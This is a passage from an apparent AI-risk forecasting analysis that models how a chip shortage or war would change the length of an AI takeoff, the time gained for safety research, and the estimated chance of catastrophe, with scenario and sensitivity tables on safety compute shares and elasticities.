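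How much harm the extra months do depends on the assumption that half the danger comes from time spent at a given level. If all of it came from advances, the extra months would do no harm, and only safety knowledge would matter. The assumption may also be too pessimistic, because a company that notices warning signs could withdraw a risky model or restrict its use. The estimate leaves this out and lowers the danger of a month at a given level only when safety knowledge grows.

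### Three shortages compared

Chips are unlikely to stop arriving for two or three years, so the next cases use a shorter shortage. The company receives no new chips for the first 12 months of takeoff, after which its compute again doubles every six months. Staff losses last throughout. The other inputs are the best guesses from earlier sections, except for the safety shares in the two war cases, which are a bad outcome and a policy:

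| | Shortage without war | War, smaller safety share | War, guaranteed safety share | Section that supplies the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of capability research (ε) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | How long a shortage would delay more capable AI |
| Elasticity of safety research (η) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much compute alignment research needs |
| Safety share of all compute (normally 4 percent) | 3.4 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent | How AI companies would divide scarce compute |
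| Safety staff effort lost | 5 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent | What a war would do to safety researchers and their funding |
| Capability staff effort lost | 2 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | What a war would do to safety researchers and their funding |
| **Length of takeoff** | 27.4 months | 27.6 months | 27.6 months | |
| **Time bought** | 1.4 months | −8.1 months | 5.7 months | |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | 77 percent | 94 percent | 66 percent | |

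As before, the compute and staff elasticities add up to 1. Time bought is measured in months of safety work at the first day's pace, and the company had planned on 31.7 such months. The shortage without war therefore adds about 4 percent to safety knowledge, while the first war subtracts 25 percent and the second adds 18 percent.

The takeoff lasts more than nine months longer in all three cases, so the delay is almost no guide to which one helps. The two war cases differ only in the safety share, which turns a loss of 8.1 months into a gain of 5.7.

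Losing safety staff also matters, but less than cutting safety's share. If the company halved that share in a war but lost no safety staff, alignment research would still lose 5.3 months to the shortage. If it lost a fifth of the safety staff but kept the share at 4 percent, alignment research would gain 1.7 months. The gain disappears when the share falls below about 3.6 percent in a war, or 3.1 percent without one. Both thresholds are close to the normal 4 percent, so even a small cut could eliminate the gain.

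In this calculation, the 5 percent share that AI Futures Project suggests as a starting minimum almost exactly offsets the loss of a fifth of the safety staff, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. But a company can change its use of chips within days, while finding the extra researchers who could use them well would take longer.

### Which inputs change the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the time bought in months:

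| Change | Shortage without war | War, smaller safety share | War, guaranteed safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | −8.1 | 5.7 |
| η is 0.25, because people still do most safety research | 5.4 | −1.1 | 4.7 |
| η is 0.7, because AI agents do nearly all of it | −3.3 | −15.7 | 6.7 |
| ε is 0.54, the low end of its range | −2.2 | −10.1 | 2.4 |
| ε is 0.9, the high end of its range | 2.7 | −7.3 | 6.8 |
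| Takeoff would have lasted 9 months | 0.7 | −2.9 | 2.3 |
| No new chips until takeoff ends | 9.0 | −2.5 | 14.5 |
| The whole backlog arrives after 12 months | −3.2 | −11.3 | 0.5 |

Without a war, the result changes sign if safety research depends on compute a little more than the best guess, or if capability research depends on it less. Both possibilities are well within the ranges from earlier sections. A forecaster who is unsure of these two elasticities shouldn't be confident that a shortage would buy any time, even if nobody cut the safety team's chips any further.

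In every row, the war loses time if the safety share is smaller and buys time if the share is guaranteed. The guarantee becomes more valuable as AI agents take over safety research. At an η of 0.7, the war loses 15.7 months with the smaller share and gains 6.7 months with the guaranteed one. Agents make safety research more vulnerable to a shortage, but they also make it easier for a company to protect that research by giving it chips.

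A rapid recovery nearly eliminates the gain, even with a guaranteed share. If the whole backlog arrives after 12 months, takeoff lasts about 20 months instead of 27, and the company passes through the most dangerous levels with more compute than it would have had there on the original schedule. This is an extreme case, more plausible after a short blockade than after a war that destroyed factories.

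The opposite extreme, with no new chips until takeoff ends, buys the most time in all three cases. It also stretches the takeoff to about 45 months and adds far more exposure. In the shortage without war, it buys 9 months of safety work, but the chance of catastrophe is 87 percent, up from 77 percent in the one-year shortage.

### Time bought and danger added

The shortage without war buys 1.4 months but still raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 77 percent. The extra knowledge alone would have lowered it to 71 percent. Longer exposure more than cancels that benefit, even though the company spends much of the year without chips at early levels of capability, where the danger is low.

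If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the changes are smaller but their directions stay the same. The shortage without war raises the chance of catastrophe to 26 percent, and the war with a smaller safety share raises it to 45 percent. With a guaranteed safety share, the chance falls to 20 percent.

That last result depends heavily on the guarantee, which a government could introduce without a shortage. On the same assumptions, raising safety's share from 4 to 5 percent at full speed, with all the planned chips and staff, would add about 12 percent to safety knowledge without adding any months of exposure. The guaranteed share in a war adds 18 percent but takes more than nine extra months.
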